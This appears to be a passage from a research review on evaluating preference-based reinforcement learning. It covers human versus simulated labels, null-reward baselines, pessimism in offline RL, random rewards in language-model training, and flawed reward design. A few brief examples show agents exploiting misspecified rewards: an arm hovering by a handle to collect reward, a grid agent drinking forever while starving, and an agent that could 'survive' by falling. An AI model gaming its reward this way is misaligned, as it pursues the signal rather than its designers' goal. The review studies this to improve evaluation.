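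Judging by regret requires knowing the best action, which a novice watching an unfamiliar robot may not know. Knox and colleagues also suspect that training or the labelling interface can lead people to judge by outcomes or by decisions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines that possibility, and adds that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn from and much research builds on it. If instructions can change the rule people use, results from human labels hold only for people instructed in a similar way.

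### Tasks with no true reward

Even studies with human labels usually score the agent by the benchmark's reward, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their own work. Christiano and colleagues taught a robot to do backflips, for which no such score existed. Yuan and colleagues similarly used 200 human labels to teach the two-legged walker to do repeated front flips. They published pictures and videos of two attempts, but these do not show how many training runs it took to produce the behaviour.

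Shin and colleagues judged the maze-circling task by plotting the agent's path. In their user study, each of the six participants' labels produced anticlockwise orbits nearly identical to those in the main experiment, which used one researcher's labels. Six successes out of six are more informative than one chosen video, although the researchers judged the orbits themselves and set no threshold for success.

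In another set of tasks, agents learned either to balance a pole hinged to a cart or to swing it round like a windmill, and they were scored by counting steps. The data came from random actions. In an episode of 200 steps, the trained agent balanced the pole for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the data. It swung the pole clockwise for 128 steps (71 in the data) and anticlockwise for 190 (72 in the data). Such a count is repeatable and easy to understand, but someone has to write the rule for it, and the rule may leave out part of the goal. In the swinging tasks, the supervisor wanted the pole to spin as fast as possible, but the count recorded only its direction and whether the cart was in view.

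Blind judging can assess how human a gait looks without a formula for it. Yuan and colleagues trained a walker with an adjustable setting for how human its gait should look, and recorded one clip at each of the settings 0.1, 0.6 and 1. Five people who did not know the settings chose the most and least human-looking clips. All five identified the most human one, a result that guessing would produce once in 243 attempts, and four identified the least human. The test used only three clips, but the judges had no stake in the answer.

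Human judges can also notice behaviour that cannot be seen from the return. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, the agent trained on human labels for walking had learned to run, and one of the published frames shows it with both feet off the ground. Its normalised return of 0.80 does not show this.

### The reply from researchers who simulate

The main objection to human studies is the time they take. At three to five seconds per judgement, the 280,000 judgements that Metcalf and colleagues collected represent about 230 to 390 hours of work, for one method on three tasks. A second method would have needed new labels, because in online training each agent produces its own clips. Using one person per pair instead of 50 would cut the hours to a fiftieth, but the labels would be noisier. Human studies have therefore stayed small, with six participants in one case and single training runs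 in another.

Experiments with human labels are also hard to repeat, because a new crowd consists of different people, who may interpret the instructions differently. This is less of a problem in offline research, where anyone can train a new method on the labels published by Yuan and colleagues, as long as the method does not need to choose its own queries.

Researchers who use simulated teachers can also point out that the error-prone ones already capture part of the difference. The crowd's ties in the first feedback round resemble the Equal teacher's, and researchers could easily let the oracle declare ties. They could simulate regret too, as Knox and colleagues did in 100 randomly generated grids, where a computer can work out the best return from every state. On a robot task, researchers would have to estimate those returns, for example from the reference agent.

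The reply supports using simulation as a cheap way to narrow down the options. It gives weaker support for using simulation to reject a method, because some methods do better with human labels. On the Atari game Breakout, Yuan and colleagues' agents scored 3.0 when trained on simulated labels and 33.5 when trained on crowd labels, so a researcher who had tested only with simulated labels would probably have abandoned the method.

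### Testing whether a ranking holds with people

A simulated ranking can still hold when scores drop under human labels. Suppose methods A, B and C score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 with oracle labels, and 0.70, 0.62 and 0.51 with human labels. Every score has fallen, but A is still the best choice. If B instead scored 0.75 with human labels, the simulated test would have led to the wrong choice, even though B's score fell by only 0.05.

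To test this, researchers would train several methods on both kinds of label, with the same tasks, feedback budgets and tuning. Two methods are too few, because their order would match by chance half the time, whereas the full order of five would match by chance only once in 120 attempts. In online training, each run would need labels for its own clips, preferably from different people, so the spread between runs includes variation in labelling. The researchers would then estimate one method's lead over another under each kind of label, with an interval around each estimate. Close methods may swap places by chance, so a reversal counts as evidence only if the intervals rule out noise as the explanation.

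The scoring should not depend entirely on the benchmark's reward either. Judges who don't know which method trained each agent could compare the finished agents, using one pair of clips for each pair of independent runs. If they preferred method A's agent in at least nine of ten pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since random choices would favour A that often only about 1% of the time. Simulated rankings would be trustworthy if they predicted both the returns under human labels and the judges' choices, on tasks that weren't used to design the simulated teacher.

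## Whether the task needs a reward at all

On several popular benchmarks, an agent trained on a null reward does about as well as the reference agent. Agents can therefore score well on these benchmarks without learning what the teacher wants, contrary to the assumption behind tests with both human and simulated labels. A preference-trained agent's high score there is no evidence that its learned reward is any good.

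Checking for this takes one more experimental condition, in which a null-reward agent trains with the same algorithm, data and settings as the others.

### D4RL without its rewards

Shin and colleagues ran this check on 17 D4RL datasets before testing their own preference-learning method. They trained one null-reward agent with every reward set to zero and another with every reward set to the dataset's average. Both agents used advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies the actions in the data but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. The table gives true returns averaged over three seeds, next to the return of a random policy. The "flow" datasets come from a traffic simulation.

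| Dataset | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flow-ring-random | −166.2 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −42.5 | 0.3% |
| flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| maze2d-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| maze2d-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| halfcheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
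| halfcheetah-medium-replay | −285.8 | 3830.2 | 3934.7 | 4138.2 | 4.6% |
| halfcheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | 4096.0 | 2.5% |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4% |
| halfcheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0% |
| hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0% |
| hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1127.4 | 1045.6 | 0.0% |
| hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 1152.1 | 0.0% |
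| hopper-medium-expert | 18.3 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623.0 | 1.2% |
| hopper-expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0% |
| kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0% |
| kitchen-mixed | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.7% |
| kitchen-partial | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0% |

The last column measures how much an agent loses without the true reward. Write $J$ for the return with the true reward, and $b$ and $w$ for the best and worst of the other three returns in the row. Then

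$$\text{degradation} = 100\% \times \frac{\max(J - b,\; 0)}{J - w}$$

On maze2d-umaze, the reference agent returned 104.4, the best alternative (the average reward) returned 56.5, and the worst (the random policy) returned 49.5. The degradation is therefore (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9/54.9, or 87.3%. On hopper-medium, the agent trained on the average reward returned 1192.8, more than the reference agent's 1152.1, so the numerator and the degradation are both 0.

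The degradation percentages printed for two kitchen tasks do not match the printed scores. On kitchen-complete, the zero-reward agent and the reference agent both score 0.3, so the degradation should be 0%, but it is printed as 25%. Rounding could explain this, since unrounded scores of 0.255 for the zero-reward agent and 0.34 for the reference agent would give 25%. Rounding cannot explain the 16.7% printed for kitchen-mixed, where the degradation should be 0% because the average-reward agent clearly beat the reference agent.

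For their main experiments, Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a degradation of about 20% or more: the two mazes, the traffic task flow-merge-random, halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete. The mazes and the traffic task most clearly need a reward. In the mazes, the data show a ball travelling to many random places, and only the reward indicates which place is the goal.

A low degradation can also mean that the algorithm failed to use the reward. With the true reward, Shin and colleagues' agent returned 467.8 on halfcheetah-expert and 4096.0 on halfcheetah-medium, so learning from the expert data had largely failed, and the null-reward agents did equally badly. These results do not support their statement that a trivial reward often gives expert performance when the data come only from experts.

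The check changes how we interpret their preference results. The next table scores the null-reward agents on the same scale as those results, with the random policy at 0 and the reference agent at 100.

| Dataset | Zero reward | Average reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 10.0 | 12.8 | 93.5 |
| maze2d-medium | −11.5 | −15.9 | 86.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 95.5 | 97.5 | 103.0 |
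| hopper-medium-replay | 91.1 | 108.0 | 98.4 |
| hopper-medium | 83.4 | 103.6 | 93.6 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored almost the same on maze2d-umaze (93.5) and hopper-medium (93.6). The preference labels account for most of the score in the maze, but on hopper-medium an agent given the same reward at every step scored higher.

### How pessimism can stand in for a reward

Copying good data explains part of this, but some null-reward agents do better than the data they learned from. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) explain how in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An offline agent cannot try an action to see what happens, so its estimates for actions missing from the data are unreliable. Most offline algorithms therefore use pessimism: they assume that whatever lies outside the data is bad. A sufficiently pessimistic agent learns to stay in situations that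 the data cover, a tendency Li and colleagues call a survival instinct.

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the algorithm counts every step outside the data as −1. The data contain steady hopping, which lasts all 1,000 steps of an episode, and reckless hopping, which ends in a fall after 100 steps, and nothing is recorded afterwards. Both have a true reward of 0.5 per step.

| Reward in the data | Estimated return, steady | Estimated return, reckless |
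|---|---|---|
| True, 0.5 per step | 500 | 50 − 900 = −850 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 − 900 = −900 |
| Negated, −0.5 per step | −500 | −50 − 900 = −950 |

The agent chooses steady hopping in all three cases, even when the reward discourages it. Real algorithms apply the penalty less directly, for instance by lowering the estimated value of rare actions, but the effect is similar.

Pessimism produces good behaviour only if the data are biased towards it. In the example, they are, because recording stops when the agent behaves badly. Li and colleagues call this a length bias and show it in a small grid world where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm found the key whether the rewards were zero, random or negated. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded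 actions, failed because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a place where the recording ends.

Expert data are biased in another way. If the expert behaved almost optimally, an agent that stays within the data has to behave like the expert, whatever reward it is trained on.

Li and colleagues also prove a general version of the claim. They treat the pessimistic agent as maximising the reward in the data while staying within the states and actions that the data cover. If every near-best solution to this constrained problem also has a nearly optimal true return, then with enough pessimism and data, the agent's true return will be nearly optimal too. They assume that the data include the behaviour of an optimal policy, and they ignore the difficulty of finding the solution in practice.

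### Sixteen thousand agents

To see how common the effect is, Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on 15 D4RL datasets (five each for the hopper, the two-legged walker and the cheetah), 15 Meta-World tasks and a set of safety tasks. On D4RL and Meta-World, they compared the true reward with three wrong ones: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward negated. The negated reward is a harsher test than a null reward because it is informative but misleading.

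Of the five algorithms, ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic by design, and IQL and CQL are widely used. The decision transformer (DT) predicts actions from a desired return and has no explicit pessimism. Each D4RL score is an average over ten seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed. The scores on two hopper datasets show both outcomes. "Falls removed" refers to agents trained on the true reward after the researchers deleted the final step of every recording that ended in a fall.

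| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| | PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| | DT | 62.4 | not run | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
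| | PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| | DT | 84.0 | not run | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

On hopper-medium, an episode's return is almost proportional to its length. The behaviour in the data scored 44.3 and behaviour cloning scored 53.3, but ATAC scored more than 91 with every wrong reward. Most of the walker datasets have a similar length bias, and the pessimistic algorithms kept the walker upright for longer than the policies that produced the data.

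The wrong rewards did worse on the medium-replay data, which are more varied and contain several ways of staying upright. With zero and negated rewards, PSPI's hopper stayed up for all 1,000 steps but scored only 32.4 and 31.0. The true reward includes a bonus of 1 per step for staying upright, so a hopper that stood still for a whole episode would score about 31 on D4RL's scale. The agent had apparently learned to stay upright without learning to move forward.

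Agents trained on wrong rewards also did poorly on the cheetah datasets, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps and so its length carries no information. At best, they usually matched the behaviour in the data. On halfcheetah-medium, CQL scored 57.2 with the true reward and between 42.7 and 43.5 with the wrong ones. Shin and colleagues found a degradation of only 2.5% on a dataset of the same name, but they used AWR, which stays closer to imitation. Whether a dataset needs a reward therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and a null-reward result for one algorithm does not carry over to another.

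The column with the falls removed is needed to interpret the collapse of IQL and CQL on the medium-replay data. Whenever Li and colleagues used a wrong reward, they deleted the final steps where the robot falls from the hopper and walker data. Otherwise the fallen state would count as part of the data, and an agent could "survive" by falling. Even with the true reward, this deletion lowered IQL's score from 61.0 to 6.1, below the 16.5 it scored when all rewards were zero. IQL's low scores with wrong rewards are therefore no evidence that it needed the right one. ATAC and PSPI hardly changed when the falls were removed, so their drop does come from the reward.

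The Meta-World results depend on a change to the benchmark. The original tasks last 500 steps whether or not the robot succeeds. Li and colleagues ended each episode at success and treated the goal as a state the agent could stay in forever, which created a length bias in favour of success. They note that data from the unmodified tasks generally have no such bias. Even with the change, results varied between tasks. CQL closed a drawer in 91% of attempts with the true reward and in 96% to 99% with the wrong ones, but its success at opening a door fell from 82% with the true reward to 12% or less with the wrong ones.

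These experiments probably overstate how well a null-reward agent does in an ordinary study. For every algorithm except DT, Li and colleagues tried up to four levels of pessimism for each combination of dataset and reward, and kept the one with the highest true score. This selection gave the null-reward agents some information about the true reward. That suits the question of whether wrong rewards can work at all. But as a control for a learned reward, a null-reward agent should use settings chosen without looking at its true return, or the same settings as the preference-trained agent.

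### Measuring the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues propose using the wrong-reward agents to measure how far a dataset favours good behaviour. Write $\hat J$ for an estimate of the best possible return, and $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ for the true returns of agents trained on the three wrong rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J}{\max\left(\hat J - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}),\; 0\right)}$$

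The estimate can be computed with D4RL scores in place of returns, taking the expert's 100 as the best possible score. ATAC's worst score on hopper-medium is 91.5, so the estimate is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 11.8. On hopper-medium-replay its worst score is 48.1, which gives 100/(100 − 48.1), or about 1.9. A value near 1 means that at least one wrong reward led to a score near 0. The value is infinite if even the worst of the three results reaches the estimated best return, as happened with ATAC on the expert data for the hopper and the walker.

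The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. With PSPI's scores, the figure for hopper-medium-replay is 1.4 instead of 1.9. The formula is also stricter than a null-reward control because it takes the worst of three results. If an all-zero reward works well on a dataset but the negated reward fails, the estimate will be low, even though a preference-trained agent's high score on that dataset would still mean little.

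### When failure ends the episode

Online agents have no survival instinct of this kind, since they can try an action and see what follows. They can still learn from a null reward if episodes end early. Gym's hopper is a one-legged robot whose episode ends when its body drops too low or tilts too far, or when a joint moves too fast. Its true reward at each step is

$$r = 1 + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert \tau \rVert^2$$

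where $\Delta x/\Delta t$ is the forward speed and $\tau$ the force applied at the joints. The 1 is the bonus for staying upright. A constant reward of 1 is identical to that first term, so an agent that maximises it learns not to fall, which is a large part of the task.

A constant reward of −1 has the opposite effect, and the hopper learns to fall at once. But in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, a reward of −1 per step trains the agent to get there quickly. Shin and colleagues report that a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often enough to imitate a trained policy on standard benchmarks, citing *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward and imitation learning by Freire, Gleave and colleagues.

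Episodes that can end early cause a particular problem for PbRL, because comparisons between segments of equal length do not determine the zero point of the learned reward. Suppose that a fast hop earns a learned reward of 0.5 per step and falls after 200 steps, while a slow one earns −0.1 per step and lasts for 1,000. The fast hop has the higher return, 100 against −100. Adding 1 to every step changes none of the predicted preferences, but the returns become 300 and 900, so the slow hop now has the higher return. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on a constant that the labels do not determine. A reward model whose output is always positive would encourage survival even before it was trained on any labels.

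Christiano and colleagues removed this cue by replacing early endings with a penalty. Shin and colleagues avoided it in their cart-pole tasks by letting every episode run its full length, even if the pole fell or the cart left the screen. Studies that use the DeepMind Control Suite's walking and running tasks or the original Meta-World tasks also avoid it.

In offline data the same information leaks through the lengths of the recordings. AWR weights each recorded action by

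$$e^{(R - V)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V$ the average return from that state, and $\beta$ a constant. If all rewards are zero, every weight is 1 and AWR reduces to behaviour cloning. Now let the reward be 1 everywhere, and suppose that one recording continues for 5 more steps from some state and another for 15. The average return is 10, so with $\beta = 5$ the weights are $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and $e^{1} = 2.72$. The agent copies the action that led to the longer recording about seven times as strongly.

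The D4RL table fits this account. On all five hopper datasets, where falls end episodes, the agent trained on the average reward earned a higher return than the one trained on zeros. It did so on three of the five cheetah datasets, where all episodes have the same length. With three seeds per result this is suggestive at most, but it means that zero and a positive constant are different controls wherever episodes can end early, and that the constant is harder to beat.

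### Datasets on which the reward matters

Choi and colleagues responded to these findings by building new offline datasets to test LiRE, their method for learning from ranked lists. For the main set, they trained SAC agents on the true reward in eight Meta-World tasks and stored all their experience until about half of the agents' attempts succeeded. They checked progress only every 50,000 steps, so the final success rate ranged from 32% to 78% across tasks. They built three datasets from the DeepMind Control Suite in the same way, stopping at about half of the final return.

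A second Meta-World set, for three tasks, mixes 600 trajectories per task:

- 50 from an expert on the task
- 50 from the expert with the object and the goal in other positions
- 100 from experts on different tasks
- 200 from a random policy
- 200 from a policy that takes the expert's action half the time and a random action otherwise

Both sets contain varied behaviour, and the original Meta-World tasks do not end early. If Li and colleagues are right, agents trained on wrong rewards should therefore do badly.

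Choi and colleagues confirmed this by training IQL agents on zero, random and negated rewards. The table gives success rates in percent on the main Meta-World set, averaged over six seeds. The last three columns show results with 500 simulated labels. The standard model fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward. The five other methods are Preference Transformer, SeqRank (an earlier method that builds short ranked lists), the method of Shin and colleagues, and two methods that learn a policy without a separate reward model.

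| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward | Standard model | Best of five other methods | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press, from above | 88.3 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 67.2 |
| Button press, behind a wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 79.1 |
| Box close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 13.2 | 51.5 |
| Dial turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 2.4 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 |
| Sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 79.8 | 94.1 | 77.5 |
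| Sweep into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 32.2 | 49.1 |
| Drawer open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Lever pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 50.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 |

Random rewards gave nearly the same results as rewards of zero. The true reward gave far better results than either on every task, so a learned reward could help. Scores above the true reward's, such as LiRE's on the task with a button behind a wall, bear on a separate question, whether the reference agent is an upper limit.

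The null-reward results also expose failures that the usual comparison hides. On Sweep Into, the standard model succeeded in 24.8% of attempts, which is 31% of the reference agent's success rate and might pass for partial learning. But zeros gave 24.7%. Subtracting the null-reward agent's score from both sides makes this visible:

$$\frac{\text{preference-trained} - \text{null}}{\text{reference} - \text{null}} = \frac{24.80 - 24.73}{78.80 - 24.73} \approx 0.001$$

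By this measure, the 500 labels contributed almost nothing, but LiRE recovered 45% of the gap on the same task. The standard model was also no better than zero rewards on the two button tasks, and doubling the labels to 1,000 did not help on any of the three tasks.

The adjustment also matters on the DeepMind Control Suite. On a walking task with a simulated humanoid, LiRE's return was 104.1 and the reference agent's was 250.9, a ratio of 0.41. An agent trained on random rewards had a return of 65.1, so LiRE closed only 21% of the gap between that agent and the reference agent.

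Choi and colleagues' appendix shows that the older, standard reward model can do better than the main results suggest. The main results used 300 training passes over the labels. With 5,000 passes, the standard model's success rate rose from 9.6% to 32.9% on the button pressed from above, from 0.1% to 25.4% on the button behind a wall, and from 24.8% to 36.0% on Sweep Into, so much of its failure came from stopping training early. Besides using ranked lists, LiRE puts the summed rewards directly into the preference formula instead of their exponentials. That change alone raised the standard model to 49.7% on Sweep Into, level with LiRE, so the ranked lists gave no further improvement on that task.

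### Where the control is missing

It is unclear how many recent papers include a null-reward agent. None of the five studies from 2025 and 2026 in the earlier comparison table reports one in its main experiments. Four train online, mostly on Meta-World tasks, where a null reward gives an agent little help. The fifth, by Rajaram and colleagues, trains offline on D4RL's locomotion data, where a null-reward control would be most informative.

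The lack of an agent trained on all-zero rewards also weakens conclusions about human labels. Yuan and colleagues' IQL agents had almost the same average score on D4RL locomotion with crowd labels as with simulated ones. The crowd may have labelled about as well as the simulated teacher, or the labels may have hardly mattered on some of these datasets, in which case the averages would have been close even if the crowd had labelled badly. Adding the all-zero baseline would help to separate these explanations.

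### Random rewards in language-model training

The same issue arises when language models are trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers usually reward the model when its answer to a mathematics or programming problem passes an automatic check. Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that some models improved even when the reward was random. So if a model improves after being rewarded for correct answers, the improvement alone does not show that it learned from their correctness.

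*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competing explanations. Shao and colleagues suspected the training algorithm's limit on the size of each update, which may favour answers that the model already finds likely. Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed this and argued that an accurate model produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Yan and colleagues (2026) pointed to contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Mao and colleagues found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which contamination cannot fully explain.

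They then tested whether the starting model matters by comparing two versions of OLMo-2, an openly published language model. One came from the end of its general training and the other from early in a further stage on selected, task-focused data. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The instructions in the prompt mattered too. When the questions were random text, a still later version improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without it.

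Many of the paper's most striking figures come from the best of many runs. In the first experiment, one run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that condition was 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires knowing which answers are correct, so this brings back information that the random reward had removed, much as tuning did in Li and colleagues' experiments. The average over all runs is therefore the fairer control.

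The size of the effect also varied across versions of the model. Early versions of OLMo-2 barely improved even when correct answers were rewarded. Later versions improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones. After the task-focused training began, some runs with random rewards improved substantially. A random-reward result from one model therefore can't replace running the control on the model being tested.

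## Whether the reference agent marks the upper limit

A normalised return of 100% means that the preference-trained agent did as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but it is not an upper limit. On a Meta-World task with a button behind a wall, Choi and colleagues trained LiRE agents that succeeded in 79.1% of attempts, while their reference agents succeeded in 56.3%, which gives a score of 141%. Shin and colleagues report scores as high as 176%, and 24 of the 80 scores in their main table exceed 100%.

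The reference agent does not necessarily mark the upper limit. That limit is $J^*$, the highest expected true return that any policy can reach on a task, whatever reward it was trained on. One algorithm produced the reference agent from limited data and training time, so its return $J_{\text{ref}}$ may be well below $J^*$. Suppose $J^*$ is 1,000, the reference agent reaches 600 and the preference-trained agent reaches 720. The preference-trained agent then has 120% of the reference agent's return and 72% of the best possible return. If the preference-trained agent's expected return really is above the reference agent's, the reference agent fell short of the best policy, but the learned reward may still be inaccurate.

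### A reward that is easier to learn from

The learned reward may give the agent more guidance than the true one. Suppose the true reward is 1 when a robot arm opens a microwave and 0 at every other step. In a five-step segment that ends with the door open, the true rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The teacher prefers this segment to one in which nothing happens. A reward model can fit that label equally well with rewards of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, which also add up to 1. An agent trained on these rewards is rewarded for approaching the handle, while the reference agent has to learn from a single reward at the end which earlier steps led to it.

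This is accidental reward shaping, and unlike potential-based shaping, it can change which policy is best. An arm that hovers beside the handle collects 0.25 per step for as long as it stays there, and may never open the door.

Choi and colleagues computed all the labels in their main experiments from the true reward, so LiRE's labels held no information about the goal that the reference agent lacked. Its lead on the wall task has to come from the form of the learned reward, from the way the researchers scored the agents, or from chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the printed spreads are standard deviations across the six seeds, the lead of 22.9 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 7 to 39 points. With 1,000 labels instead of 500, LiRE reached 81.5%. (On the dial-turning task, LiRE's lead of 3.7 points has an interval from about −8 to 15, so chance could easily explain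 that one.)

The form of the reward clearly mattered. The table gives success rates on the wall task with 500 labels and 300 training passes.

| Training pairs | Exponential preference formula | Linear preference formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| Pairs from ranked lists | 1.3% | 79.1% |

LiRE's linear formula leaves out the exponentials used in the usual one. For the two formulas to predict the same preferences, a segment's total reward under LiRE's must equal the exponential of its total under the usual one. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 under the usual formula become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 under LiRE's. The gap between the worst and middle segments grows from 1 to 4.7, and the gap between the middle and best from 1 to 12.7. Choi and colleagues suggest that this stretching helps the agent tell the best behaviour from the merely good.

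Their algorithm, IQL, makes that plausible. Like AWR, it imitates recorded actions and gives exponentially more weight to the better ones, so wider gaps between rewards make it copy the best actions more selectively. With ranked lists and the exponential formula, longer training raised success from 1.3% to 36.8%, still below the reference agent. The same kind of labels therefore produced agents both better and worse than the reference agent, depending on how the researchers turned them into a reward. Training a reference agent on a similarly stretched true reward would test whether stretching alone accounts for the lead.

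The advantage also depends on having enough labels. Choi and colleagues write that LiRE beats training on the true reward on this task with only 100 labels, but their appendix gives 53.3% with 200 labels, slightly below the reference agent's 56.3%.

### When the training reward is not the goal

Both agents in the wall task trained on a dense reward, or on labels derived from one, but the researchers scored them by success rate, as Lee and colleagues do on B-Pref's robot-arm tasks. An agent that maximises a dense return need not be the one that succeeds most often, as in this invented example:

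| | Success rate | Return when it succeeds | Return when it fails | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 60% | 4,200 | 1,500 | 3,120 |
| Preference-trained agent | 80% | 3,400 | 1,000 | 2,920 |

The reference agent finishes quickly when it succeeds and gets close to the goal when it fails, and the dense reward rewards both. The preference-trained agent achieves 133% of the reference agent's success rate but 94% of its return. The reference agent therefore did better at maximizing return, which it was trained to do, but the test measured success rate.

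LiRE's stretched reward may gain from this difference. A policy whose two segments each total 2 ties at 4 with a policy whose segments total 1 and 3, but after stretching, the first gets 14.8 and the second 22.8. Stretching therefore favours behaviour that reaches the highest rewards, which in Meta-World usually come with finishing the task. On all three DeepMind Control Suite tasks, where Choi and colleagues scored agents by return, LiRE stayed below the reference agent, at 63%, 98% and 41%. These are different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, and returns on the wall task itself would be more informative.

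Benchmarks use dense rewards because success alone is often too rare a signal to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people design such rewards, and what happens when the rewards are used with another algorithm, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 reinforcement learning practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Such tuning can fit a reward to one algorithm as well as to the task.

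Their test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the goal is to spend as many of them as possible without hunger. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers can train an agent on any such reward and then score it by the real goal, the number of steps without hunger.

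They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents met the goal. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of only 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. In a smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Over 5,000 episodes, one reward produced 232,055 steps without hunger with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. When the researchers repeated that extreme case 30 times, the difference shrank but remained large, with 90% intervals of 94,790 to 182,944 for DDQN and −29,040 to 59,114 for A2C.

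The same experiments show that a dense reward does not always help. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the goal itself, which gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All but one of them added rewards for intermediate progress, although the algorithms could learn from a reward for the goal alone. For 53% of them, the best policy under the final reward failed at the real goal in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step while the agent starves. Most participants had judged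 how good each situation was without working out what an agent would do to accumulate reward over time.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that worked much better with one of three standard algorithms. These figures come from a single toy environment and one-hour sessions, and benchmark designers can take far longer. They are still a reason to check whether any benchmark's reward specifies the goal or only helps an agent reach it. If it only helps, the reference agent's success rate measures how well the reward suits one algorithm, and a learned reward can help more without being closer to what anyone wants.

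People can judge clips by the goal and ignore the benchmark's reward, so their labels may contain information that the reward leaves out. This could also raise the score of an agent trained on human labels above 100%, and it may explain why human labels beat the oracle's on Ant in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

### Weak reference agents

Shin and colleagues report their highest score, 176.4, on halfcheetah-expert. On their scale, where the random policy scores 0 and the reference agent scores 100, this corresponds to a return of about 1,044, far below the 4,096 that their reference agent reached on medium-quality data.

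A table in their appendix compares the returns of AWR, the algorithm in their main experiments, with those of three other offline algorithms trained on the true reward.

| Dataset | Random policy | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-expert | −285.8 | 467.8 | 63.6 | 11,329.1 | 258.2 |
| kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| maze2d-medium | 44.8 | 134.6 | 106.6 | 18.6 | 107.9 |
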